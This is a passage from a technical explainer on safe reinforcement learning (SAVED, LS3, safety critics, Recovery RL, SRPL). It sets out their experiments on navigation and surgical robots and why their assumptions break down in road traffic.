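|---|---|---|---|
| LMPC, Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016 | Nonlinear, no disturbances | Known exactly | Constraints always hold; cost never rises |
| LMPC, Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019 | Linear, bounded disturbances | Known | Constraints always hold; worst-case cost never rises |
| ABC-LMPC, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | Nonlinear, bounded random disturbances | Known | Constraints always hold; expected cost never rises |
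| SAVED, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | Nonlinear, random | Learned from data | None |

SAVED departs from the theory in other ways. Its value function is an estimate, whereas LMPC uses the lowest recorded cost, so a new plan with a lower estimated cost than the last episode may turn out to have a higher actual cost. Its safe set includes states the robot has never visited, and the cross-entropy method may miss a good plan even when one exists.

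The safe-set condition can still help. A robot that plans to return to familiar states is planning to return to where its model has the most data, so its predictions should be better there. That is a sensible reason to expect fewer accidents, but it isn't enough to estimate how many fewer. Thananjeyan and colleagues left safety guarantees to future work. Two years later, the theoretical guarantees in Thananjeyan's thesis still applied only to known dynamics.

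The first theorem guarantees that the LMPC controller always has at least one permitted plan. Because SAVED loses this guarantee, it may reach a step where every sequence fails one test or the other, perhaps because the robot has entered a state that its model predicted badly. The published pseudocode has no instruction for this case. A car that had strayed into the wrong lane would need one, and some later methods train a separate recovery policy to take over when the estimated risk is too high.

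## How safe was SAVED in practice, and would it work in traffic?

SAVED has no safety guarantee, so the evidence for its safety comes from experiments. It never hit an obstacle in simulated navigation, but on a real surgical robot it sometimes broke its constraint while learning. Conditions stayed nearly the same from one attempt to the next in all these experiments, which is rarely true of traffic.

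### Navigation without a collision

Thananjeyan and colleagues began with four simulated tasks in which a controller pushes a point mass, a dot with a position and a velocity, to a goal against drag and small random disturbances. In the first task, the point mass travels 100 units with no obstacles. In the second, a large obstacle blocks the direct route. In the third, the obstacle has a small channel through it, and in the fourth, it surrounds the goal except for a small entrance.

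SAVED received 50 demonstrations for each of the first three tasks and 100 for the fourth. The demonstrations were slow, averaging 68 to 78 steps. SAVED planned 15 steps ahead, and on the tasks with obstacles $\beta$ was 1, its strictest setting.

Each algorithm had three training runs per task, and SAVED never hit an obstacle in the first 100 attempts of any run. If those 300 attempts per task were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the collision rate was below about 1%. The evidence is somewhat weaker because attempts within a run share the same networks, and the networks keep changing.

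The comparison included several other methods, all with the same demonstrations:

- Behavior cloning copies the demonstrations and does nothing else.
- PETSfD is the PETS planner with a model trained first on the demonstrations. It has no value function, so it has to plan all the way to the goal, 25 to 35 steps ahead.
- PETSfD Dense is similar but uses the distance to the goal as its cost, which tells it at every step whether it is getting closer.
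- SACfD and OEFD are model-free methods that start from the demonstrations.

The planners used the same collision check as SAVED. The model-free methods could not check a plan, so they received a penalty of 100 for a collision, compared with 1 for each step outside the goal.

PETSfD, SACfD and OEFD never reached the goal in their first 100 attempts on any of the four tasks, but mostly avoided the obstacles. They had few collisions partly because they made so little progress. SAVED's clean record is more impressive because it also completed the tasks.

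Behavior cloning and PETSfD Dense sometimes succeeded more often than SAVED, although cloning never became faster than the demonstrations. PETSfD Dense also found better routes on the first and third tasks, helped by its more informative cost. After 10,000 attempts, SACfD's best routes took between 17 and 24 steps, which Thananjeyan and colleagues considered comparable to what SAVED achieved within 100 attempts.

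The SAVED paper also varied the collision penalty for the model-free methods on the second task. A high penalty kept the robot away from the obstacle but made it learn the task much more slowly, while a low one led to more successes but also more risk. Designers of driving rewards have the same difficulty with crash penalties.

Two further simulations had no constraints, so they measured learning speed but not safety. In one, a PR2 robot arm reached for a point, and in the other, a Fetch robot picked up a block and moved it to a target. SAVED learned faster than the other methods on both tasks, but the model-free methods ended up with better policies. After 10,000 attempts, SACfD's best result was 9 steps on the reaching task, and both SACfD and OEFD got down to 6 steps on the block task.

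### Tying knots on a surgical robot

The main physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are delicate and hard to control precisely. One arm had to wrap a thread around the other, which then pulled the end through to form a knot. SAVED learned only the wrapping motion, and the rest was hand-coded.

SAVED started from 100 demonstrations, planned 10 steps ahead and used $\beta = 0.8$. The arm had to stay inside a 1 cm tube around the demonstrated path, and leaving the tube counted as a violation even if the arm hit nothing. Thananjeyan and colleagues found it useful to allow some risk because the tube was so tight. As a precaution separate from the algorithm, they also limited each movement to 1 cm.

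Fifty training attempts took about an hour. SAVED succeeded on more than 75% of them, with occasional violations. PETSfD rarely left the tube but almost never completed the motion, and SACfD almost always left the tube and never completed it. After training, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 attempts, and the slowest took 25 steps, well under the demonstrations' average.

Twenty successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. In the 2022 thesis that collects this line of work, Thananjeyan recalled having to stay near the robots constantly during experiments in case of a serious failure, though mostly with nothing to do. Thananjeyan also regretted not having tried the algorithms on a wider variety of real systems, partly because of the pandemic.

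### Two failures on a figure of eight

In another test on the surgical robot, the arm had to trace a figure eight inside a 1 cm pipe. The path crosses itself in the middle, and SAVED learned to turn there and go straight to the goal, skipping part of the figure.

SAVED's rules allowed this shortcut because the arm was inside the pipe and its plans ended near states from successful demonstrations. The shortcut also reached the goal sooner. The state did not include how much of the figure the arm had already traced, so SAVED could not distinguish the first pass through the crossing from the second. Thananjeyan and colleagues had to split the path into two pieces that did not cross, train on each separately and join the results. SAVED then succeeded on over 80% of training attempts on each piece.

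PETSfD failed differently, leaving the pipe on almost every attempt even though it used the same constraint check with a stricter $\beta$ of 1. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspected that its 30-step plans were too long, because the cross-entropy method had little chance of finding a sequence that stayed inside the pipe throughout.

Suppose each step of a randomly drawn sequence has an 80% chance of staying inside. About 11% of 10-step sequences will pass the check, but only about 0.12% of 30-step sequences will. A planner that draws a few hundred 30-step sequences may find none that pass, and the robot must still act. A constraint check therefore helps only if the planner can find plans that pass it. SAVED's value function measures only how quickly the robot finishes the task, but it also helps with safety because it allows the planner to use short plans.

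### What the safety depended on

To see which parts of SAVED mattered, Thananjeyan and colleagues changed one setting at a time on the second navigation task.

Lowering $\beta$ led to many more collisions. At $\beta=0$, where the planner ignores the obstacle, most attempts ended in a collision or some other failure. So the absence of collisions in navigation depended on the strictest setting, which the surgical robot did not use.

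In the tests, SAVED barely explored and its model stayed poor when the width $\alpha$ was too small. When $\alpha$ was too large, training was unstable at first, as the robot entered unsafe regions. The right value varied between tasks, from 0.05 on the surgical robot to 15 for the simulated reaching arm. A designer therefore has to tune it, and on a real vehicle, trying a value that is too large could cause an accident.

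Without the safe set, SAVED could still complete the navigation tasks, but it succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles. The number of demonstrations mattered less. Twenty were enough for consistent success, and with ten it succeeded some of the time. It also worked with demonstrations five times as slow as its final policy.

### Moving the start and the goal

SAVED needs nearly the same start and the same goal on every attempt. ABC-LMPC, the version with a proof for known dynamics, relaxes this. (The letters stand for "adjustable boundary conditions".)

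To reach a new starting point, the controller picks a state in the safe set and plans a short excursion towards the desired start that must end back in the safe set. It tries the excursion five times. If all five return, it starts the next attempt from a state near the end of one of them. The reachable region grows in this way until it includes the desired start.

The controller reuses old data for a new goal. If earlier attempts passed through the new goal on their way to the old one, the controller cuts them off at that point and treats the first part of each as a success. The states in those parts become the safe set for the new goal.

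In simulation, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the controller 100 demonstrations that started 25 units from the goal, then had it gradually move its start back to 70 units away. It reached that start within 16 rounds without violating a constraint. Four rounds later, its attempts averaged 29 steps, compared with 21 for SAVED's best result with 100 demonstrations from the distant start. The method also swung a pendulum upright without demonstrations by widening its range of angles and then switching goals.

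The expansion requires a usable path back from the goal towards the new start and a sensible measure of distance. Both are easy to provide for a dot in an open plane but harder on a one-way road.

### From coordinates to camera images

SAVED was also limited by the size of the state. *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to camera images. It uses a *latent space*, a compressed description learned by a neural network, to reduce an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colors from 12,288 numbers to 32. The planner then predicts how those 32 numbers will change.

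In place of SAVED's distance rule, LS3 trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the safe set. States from successful attempts count as positive examples, and most others as negative. This creates a problem when an attempt starts well and fails later, because its early states were perfectly good. LS3 therefore trains the classifier $f$ towards the target

$$\max\big(\mathbb{1}[s_t\text{ was part of a success}],\;\gamma_S\,f(s_{t+1})\big)$$

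A state from a failed attempt gets a target of $\gamma_S$ instead of 0 if it leads directly to a state that the classifier rates at 1. In the hardest simulated task $\gamma_S$ was 0.9, so such a state still counted as mostly safe.

A plan must end in a state whose rating meets a threshold, which starts at 0.8 in most tasks. If the planner finds no such plan, it multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.64, then to 0.51. This handles a case that SAVED's pseudocode left open, but it relaxes the rule just when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

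LS3 also has to learn to recognize violations. SAVED could check a state's coordinates against a known obstacle, but LS3's planner works only with predicted latent states, so it uses a second classifier trained on examples of violations. For the navigation task, Wilcox and colleagues collected 50 trajectories that deliberately headed for the obstacle, which does no damage in simulation.

LS3 was tested in ten training runs on each of three simulated tasks: steering a dot around an obstacle, moving a two-jointed arm around a forbidden zone, and pushing three blocks across a table without knocking them off.

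| Task | Completed, with safe set | Completed, without | Violations, with safe set | Violations, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

These figures cover all attempts during training. They are the most direct evidence that a safe set reduces violations as well as failures, though the difference in violations on the pushing task is within the margin of error. They also show how much harder it is to stay safe when working from images, since LS3 broke a constraint in about one in ten attempts on two of the three tasks.

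SACfD had fewer violations than LS3 on the pushing task, at 3.3%. Wilcox and colleagues attributed this to its lower success rate of 42.5%, which meant it spent less time near the edge of the table. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because LS3 had about 17 violations for every 100 tasks it completed, while SACfD had about 8.

On a da Vinci robot, LS3 also learned to guide a cable around an obstacle using camera images. It started from 420 demonstrations and 150 random trajectories, and became more efficient than the demonstrator. It had fewer violations than SACfD and a version of SACfD with a recovery policy, neither of which learned the task.

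### What has come of these ideas since 2025

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* that this approach can fail when demonstrations are scarce. They ran an LS3-style learner on three simulated navigation tasks. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it never learned the simplest one, getting round a block. Early failures shrank the safe set, which made the planner more cautious, until the robot hardly left its starting point.

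Quessy and colleagues' remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, deletes the last 25 episodes from memory if the results have been poor. With it, 25 demonstrations were enough for the simplest task. But some of the deleted episodes may show where the danger is. They presented the benefit in terms of reward, so the effect on collisions is less clear.

Their third task is relevant to traffic because part of the state was hidden. The robot controlled its acceleration but could not observe its velocity. With forgetting, 125 demonstrations were enough to learn the task reliably, while no number they tried was enough without it.

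*SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, including Rosolia, 2026) addresses slow planning. It keeps the safe set but replaces the cross-entropy method with MPPI, which averages many sampled action sequences, giving more weight to the better ones. It runs this search in parallel with many different penalties for breaking a constraint, then chooses the best-scoring plan that satisfies every constraint, or the plan with the smallest violation if none does. On a small off-road vehicle with an onboard graphics processor, it made more than 100 decisions a second.

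*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combined planning from images with a probabilistic guarantee. Its planner, SLS², keeps its plans in regions that its data cover well, which serves a similar purpose to using past successes as a safe set. SLS² measures its model's errors on data held back from training, uses them to calculate a margin around each plan, and accepts the plan only if the whole margin is safe.

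In 35 simulated trials per task, SLS² was safe every time when moving a rope around an obstacle and when moving an arm within a joint limit, and 94% of the time when carrying a cube below a height limit. Without the margin, the same kind of planner was safe in only about 30% of the cube trials. The guarantee assumes that the model's errors in use are *exchangeable* with those in the calibration data, which roughly means that they come from the same distribution. That assumption can fail without warning when a robot encounters something new.

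### SAVED's assumptions on a public road

Road driving easily meets SAVED's requirement for successful demonstrations, since people make enormous numbers of trips every day and most arrive without a crash. The other requirements are much harder to meet.

SAVED assumes a fixed start and goal. For a merging car, the starting state includes the positions and speeds of all the vehicles around it, and that combination practically never repeats, even on a daily commute. ABC-LMPC can gradually extend the range of starts, but only through states that it can reach and return from safely, and it can't set the positions of the surrounding vehicles.

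The state must also be small. If ten vehicles are nearby, and each has two position coordinates, a speed and a heading, they add 40 numbers to the car's own four. If the range of each number were divided into ten intervals, the four-number state in SAVED's navigation tests would have 10,000 combinations, which the robot could cover reasonably well with experience. A 44-number state would have $10^{44}$, so almost every state would be far from any stored one, unless the designer made $\alpha$ so large that it no longer excluded much. LS3 avoids measuring these distances, but its classifier would still have to classify traffic situations unlike any in its training data.

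SAVED also needs a test for violations that works on predicted states. This was simple in the navigation tasks because the obstacles did not move. On a road, the test has to predict what other drivers will do in order to tell whether a piece of lane will be free in two seconds. Learning the test from examples, as LS3 does, requires examples of crashes. Nath and colleagues avoided running into anything by labeling simulated images as safe or unsafe, but this would work for cars only as far as the simulated traffic was realistic.

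Conditions also have to be repeatable, because even on an empty road the weather can make a stored state unsafe. The highest speed at which a car can hold a bend without sliding is roughly $v=\sqrt{\mu g r}$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tire and road, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ is the radius of the bend. For a radius of 50 metres, the limit is about 21 metres per second on dry asphalt with $\mu=0.9$, and about 12 on packed snow with $\mu=0.3$. A car that took the bend at 18 metres per second on dry asphalt would add that state to its safe set, but could slide off the road if it returned to the same state on snow.

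Other drivers are a bigger problem because their behavior can change from one minute to the next. Like the robot at the gap where it gets stuck half the time, a car needs only one lucky success to add a state to its safe set. If a merge works only when the driver behind brakes, and that happens one time in three, five attempts have an 87% chance of adding the state just before the merge to the set. SAVED has no rule for removing that state after a failure, although failures do change its dynamics model and value estimates, which may steer the car away. LS3's classifier is better because it also learns from failures, but it still can't identify which kind of driver is behind the car.

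Engineers have made more progress on slow replanning than on the other obstacles to using these methods in traffic. With LS3's settings for the navigation task, choosing one action takes up to 500,000 predictions (1,000 sequences × 20 rollouts × 5 steps × 5 rounds of search). SLS² takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision, during which a car merging at 16 metres per second would travel 6 to 10 metres. SIT-LMPC shows that a different search method and suitable hardware can make replanning fast enough, at least for a small vehicle.

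Another option is to train a fast policy to imitate the slow planner. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (2019) did this with PETS and reported policies that ran up to 80 times faster in simulation and decided up to 20 times faster on a surgical robot. A car driven this way would be less safe, because a policy that only imitates a planner no longer checks its actions against the constraints before taking them.

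### Why a racetrack fits better

A car alone on a racetrack meets almost all of these requirements. It drives the same road and returns to the same line every lap, so each lap is a new attempt at the same task. The edges of the track don't move, so it is easy to check a predicted state for violations.

*Vehicle Drift Emergence* (Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example that uses LMPC. Six numbers describe the simulated car: its position (two numbers), heading, speed, rate of turn and *sideslip*, the angle between where the car points and where it is going. The road surface is uniform and does not change during a run. The controller decides what to do every 0.05 seconds and plans towards states from the two most recent laps it accepted.

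The controller accepts a lap only if the car stayed on the track to within 2 cm and met other conditions. After an accepted lap, it allows slightly more sideslip and faster turning on the next, and after a rejected one it allows less. The car began with ordinary cautious driving on a slippery surface. By lap 11 it was drifting through one corner, and by lap 30 in several places, although its objective had no term for drifting. Zhao and colleagues also ran the controller in real time on dedicated hardware connected to a simulated car.

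This worked because what the car learned on lap 10 was still true on lap 11. It also shows that a car whose only aim is to finish sooner keeps moving closer to the limit of its tires. SAVED's task cost sets the same aim, and few passengers would want to commute in a car that drove that way. Even on a track, a second car brings back the main difficulty of traffic, because a line through a corner that was clear on the previous lap may now be blocked.

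## Can a learned estimate of risk prevent a crash?

SAVED counts a state as safe once the robot has succeeded from it, but a car in traffic almost never encounters the same state twice. A *safety critic* is a neural network that also learns from failures. Given a state and a possible action, it estimates the discounted probability of a later violation. A car could use this estimate in a new situation if the network generalizes correctly from similar ones. The estimate can prevent a crash only if it rises while the car still has a safe alternative.

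### How a critic learns from violations

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, defined the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ by a recursion, which amounts to this:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a violation}\\ \gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes there. The risk is 1 if a violation is happening now, and otherwise it is the discounted average risk of the next step. Each episode ends at its first violation, so with $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$ the critic estimates the probability that a violation ever happens.

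Suppose a car crashes at step 50 and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8. The target at step 50 is 1. As training continues, the target becomes 0.8 at step 49, 0.64 at step 48, and so on back through the recording. If half of the recorded drives that pass through the state at step 48 avoid the crash, the estimate there settles near 0.32. SAVED learns its remaining task cost by the same temporal-difference method.

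The designer only has to supply a yes-or-no label for each recorded state, and not a test for predicted states, as SAVED requires.

A learned estimate of risk is specific to one policy. A gap that is dangerous for a beginner may be safe for a skilled driver, so the same state and action can have different correct risk values under two policies. A critic therefore has to keep learning as the policy changes.

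### Rejecting risky actions

Srinivasan and colleagues built a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) around this critic. The robot first practices an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and trains the critic there. It then learns a harder task. At each step the policy draws several candidate actions, and SQRL discards those whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is above a threshold $\epsilon$. It chooses among the rest according to the probabilities the policy gives them. If every candidate exceeds the threshold, the robot takes the least risky one. SQRL also uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to propose fewer risky actions.

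The critic's training data must be chosen carefully. A critic trained on a reckless beginner's driving would rate even a cautious approach to a junction as dangerous, because the beginner usually did something foolish right afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on a policy whose actions were already being screened. During practice they also favored actions just below the threshold, from which the critic learns most about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

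Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a goal either by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a long detour, and it fell in about 1% of attempts while learning. In another, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, and about three times as often without a critic. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube by a larger angle than it had practised. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an unconstrained learner performed the rotation better. They described the learned safety rule as overly cautious on this task.

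They also proved that every policy SQRL tries on the harder task keeps its discounted failure probability within $\epsilon$. The proof needs four assumptions, which they did not impose in the experiments:

- The critic is exactly right about every state and action the robot has experienced.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.
- The practice data cover every state and action that comes up later.
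- Every safe state offers an action that leads to another safe state.

Traffic violates all of the proof's assumptions to some degree. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the driver ahead has a 1% chance of braking too suddenly for the car to react, a crash is possible, but its probability is below the minimum the proof requires. In the instant before an unavoidable collision, the car has not yet crashed, but no action will keep it safe.

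### Overestimating risk on purpose

Screening fails if the critic rates a dangerous action as safe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by training the critic to overestimate risk. The training objective raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. These adjustments roughly cancel when the policy repeats what it has done before, but the increase remains when it proposes something new.

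If a car has entered a roundabout at 8 metres per second hundreds of times and its policy now proposes 12, the critic will rate the higher speed as riskier than the evidence alone suggests. At each step, the robot draws up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none of them meets the threshold.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved a limit on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability,

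$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\;\le\;\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right)$$

The designer chooses $\chi$, the acceptable failure probability. The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks as the robot collects more data, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the change in the policy. It depends on the trust region's size $\delta$, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and on $\epsilon_C$, the largest average change in risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

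This allowance can be too large for the limit to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.01$, the fraction is about 0.14, and the factor in front of the brackets raises it to 14. A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 14 is uninformative. The overestimate $\Delta$ can cancel the fraction, but it would have to be about 0.14, which is 14 times $\epsilon_C$. The theorem is correct, but it gives a useful limit only if the critic is very pessimistic or the updates are very small.

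In five simulated tasks, including navigation, pushing blocks and walking, the method reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, but did not eliminate them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledged that a learner has to fail a few times if it starts with no data and receives a signal only when it fails. Failures occurred even when they set $\chi$ to 0, because the untrained critic was inaccurate. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limits.

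### Handing control to a recovery policy

Rejecting unsafe actions works only if the policy also proposes a safe one. A policy that has learned to merge quickly might propose a hundred slightly different ways to accelerate when the car needs to brake. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a separate *recovery policy*, trained to move away from danger. Several of the researchers had also developed SAVED.

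The *task policy* learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the estimated risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues separated the two to avoid the compromise that a single policy has to make between finishing the task and avoiding danger. At each step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the risk is at most a threshold $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

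This handover complicates learning. Suppose the task policy proposes to accelerate, the recovery policy brakes instead, and the car loses time. If the algorithm records that the car braked and lost time, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and will probably make it again. Recovery RL therefore *relabels* the action. The task policy's training data pairs the proposal to accelerate with the lost time, as if accelerating had caused it, so the task policy learns that such proposals lose time. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action the car actually took.

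Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task that Thananjeyan and colleagues used to test the effect of removing parts of the method. But relabelling means that the task policy is never trained on the crashes its proposed actions would have caused, so there is no reason to expect it to drive safely without the recovery policy.

The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a network that learns to output low-risk actions directly. The model-based version uses PETS, the planner behind SAVED, to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total estimated risk. For camera images, it plans with a compressed description of the image. The model-based version did much better when a robot had to handle objects, perhaps because looking several steps ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

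### What Recovery RL needed and how it performed

Before learning a task, Recovery RL trains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these by starting the robot in various places and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For tasks with blocks, they guided a gripper towards a block and added random movements near it so that the block was likely to topple. Each data set contained 6,000 to 20,000 *transitions*, or single steps from one state to the next.

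In one of the block tasks, pretraining on 1,000 transitions was enough for good performance, and results became much worse only with fewer. Most of the benefit came from the recorded violations, since skipping pretraining hurt results far more than stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning during the task.

The tests of Recovery RL covered six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, and one physical task, with three. The simulated tests compared it with SQRL, a fixed penalty and several methods based on Lagrange multipliers. The physical task was to guide an arm of the da Vinci surgical robot to within 2 millimetres of a target, using camera images and avoiding 3D-printed obstacles.

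Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its successes divided by its violations, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. On this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the physical robot.

However, robots with very different safety records can get the same ratio. A robot with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, as does one with 1,000 successes and 90 violations (1,001 divided by 91). A robot that never moves scores 1, the same as one with 100 successes and 100 violations. The ratio is also unstable when violations are rare. After 100 successes, a single violation cuts the score from 101 to 50.5. Thananjeyan and colleagues also reported successes and violations separately, and by those counts Recovery RL was generally among the safest methods. Where another method was safer, it completed fewer tasks.

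The score also leaves out the violations in the pretraining data. All the methods with a safety critic had the same data, so the comparison between them is fair, but a car owner would want to count every crash. The designers also tuned each method to get the best ratio, and tuning on a real car would cause more violations.

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations happened. The table below gives ranges across the policy's two versions and leaves out two simple navigation tasks that had almost no violations.

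| Task | Recorded transitions | Those with a violation | Later violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| The same, with another arm moving nearby | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Physical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In most tasks, the critic usually gave a warning, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Some of these warnings may have come too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues found the pattern encouraging because a robot could call a human supervisor instead. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar approach for a car, in which an expert takes over when a weighted sum of the predicted violation probability and the model's uncertainty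 is too high.

On the physical robot, the critic rated the situation as acceptable before every violation, so a supervisor would have had no warning to respond to. The critic also missed many more dangers when another arm was moving nearby, which is the task most like traffic.

### How far ahead the critic can see

The discount factor limits how early the critic can warn of a crash. If a crash is certain in $k$ steps, its discounted risk is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}$. For one navigation task, Recovery RL used a discount factor of 0.8 and a risk threshold of 0.3. Since $0.8^5\approx 0.33$ and $0.8^6\approx 0.26$, even a perfectly accurate critic with these settings can flag an inevitable crash at most 5 steps ahead.

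If a car with the same settings makes ten decisions a second and approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, the warning comes 0.5 seconds before impact, when the lorry is 10 metres away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. Even if the car or an alert human supervisor brakes fully from the moment of the warning, the car still hits the lorry at about 15 metres per second.

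To give 2.5 seconds of warning, the discounted risk has to exceed 0.3 when the crash is 25 steps away. This requires $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{25}>0.3$, or a discount above about 0.953. The discounts in Recovery RL's tests ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, and each had its own threshold. These settings would flag a crash that is certain to happen two to eight steps ahead, which may be enough for a slow robot arm.

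Few crashes are certain in advance. With a discount of 0.953, if a crash has a 50% chance of happening, the estimated risk crosses the threshold only 10 steps ahead, so the warning shrinks to one second. At a 25% chance, the estimate never crosses the threshold, however close the crash is. The designer could lower the threshold, but the car would then intervene more often when nothing was wrong.

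Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that if the discount was too high, the estimated risk spread through the whole space until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. Suppose a beginner's policy crashes at random, on average once every 20 seconds. Its estimated risk in an ordinary state is about 0.09 with a discount of 0.953 and about 0.33 with a discount of 0.99. The higher estimate is above the threshold everywhere, so the recovery policy would never give up control.

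### Telling the policy how close danger is

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, argued that filters and penalties both tend to make a learner too cautious, because its earliest experiences have a lasting influence and are mostly failures. They showed the effect in a small grid world where an agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. An ordinary learner came to rate every square as bad and moved back and forth among two or three squares near the start. When the agent could also observe each square's distance from the water, it explored the island and learned to reach the goal.

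A car has no direct measure of its distance from a safety violation, so SRPL learns to predict one. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps left before a violation. If a trip ends in a crash at step 40, the state at step 37 gets the label 3. If a trip has no violation, all its states get the maximum label, which means "safe within the horizon". A network then learns how likely each label is for a given state. For a car close behind a lorry, it might predict a 20% chance of a violation in three steps and an 80% chance of none within the horizon.

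SRPL adds this prediction to the state that the policy receives. It doesn't block any actions itself, so it can work alongside a safety critic or a constrained policy method. The network learns from stored experience gathered by many versions of the policy, which Mani and colleagues found worked better than training on the latest policy alone. Adding a single number for the current policy's risk gave no improvement, probably because the method they were extending already estimated that risk.

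In one test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. Adding SRPL to CPO, the constrained policy method, cut the number of drops during training from about 6,700 to 4,800 and raised the average reward by more than two thirds. SRPL also reduced collisions in a driving simulator. Even with SRPL, though, the robot hand failed thousands of times during training, which for a car would mean thousands of crashes.

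The prediction has a limited horizon, so it can miss distant dangers, as a low discount factor does. Mani and colleagues gave the example of a long single track that leads to an unsafe place. Entering the track is the fatal decision, but the prediction there is "safe" because the danger is too many steps away. They considered such cases unusual. A car that needs 25 steps to stop has a milder form of the problem, since the horizon must cover at least 25 steps for the warning to be useful.

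### Someone has to supply the crashes

All these methods learn about danger from violations, so their training data must include some. In Recovery RL's data, between 2% and 17% of the transitions contained a violation. If a person drove for an hour a day and crashed once in ten years, a recording at ten steps a second would contain about 131 million steps and one crash. A critic that always predicted zero risk would be almost perfectly accurate on that data.

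Srinivasan and colleagues suggested learning from records of car accidents. A large fleet could collect many such records, along with near misses if the designer counts them as violations. But the records include only the accidents that human drivers have. A learning car may create danger in other ways, such as by stopping where no person would, and the critic has no examples of these to learn from.

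A critic can be badly wrong outside its training conditions. *SEVI* (2026) tested critics on robot tasks and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a critic's accuracy on unsafe runs and its accuracy on safe runs. Random guessing scores 0.5. In unfamiliar conditions, an SQRL-style critic scored 0.66 at plucking blocks and 0.58 at inserting a USB plug. A critic that also estimated its own uncertainty did clearly better, scoring 0.80 and 0.74, but was still far from reliable.

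As the policy improves, violations become rarer, and recent data consist almost entirely of safe driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes how a critic can then forget earlier kinds of failure. To prevent this, the paper's method keeps unsafe examples in a separate store and includes a fixed share of them in training. This preserves what the critic has learned about those failures, but it can't teach the critic about kinds of failure that aren't in the store.

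### Why critics tend to underestimate risk

Even with enough violations to learn from, a critic tends to underestimate the risk of the actions the policy chooses, because the policy favors actions that look safe. Suppose five actions each have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 0.18, so a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate will usually take more risk than the critic predicts. The recursion then passes the low estimate back to earlier steps.

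In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested CPO and a method based on Lagrange multipliers by comparing the critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost during training. These errors lead directly to violations because the learner favors actions with high reward and low estimated risk, including dangerous actions whose risk has been underestimated.

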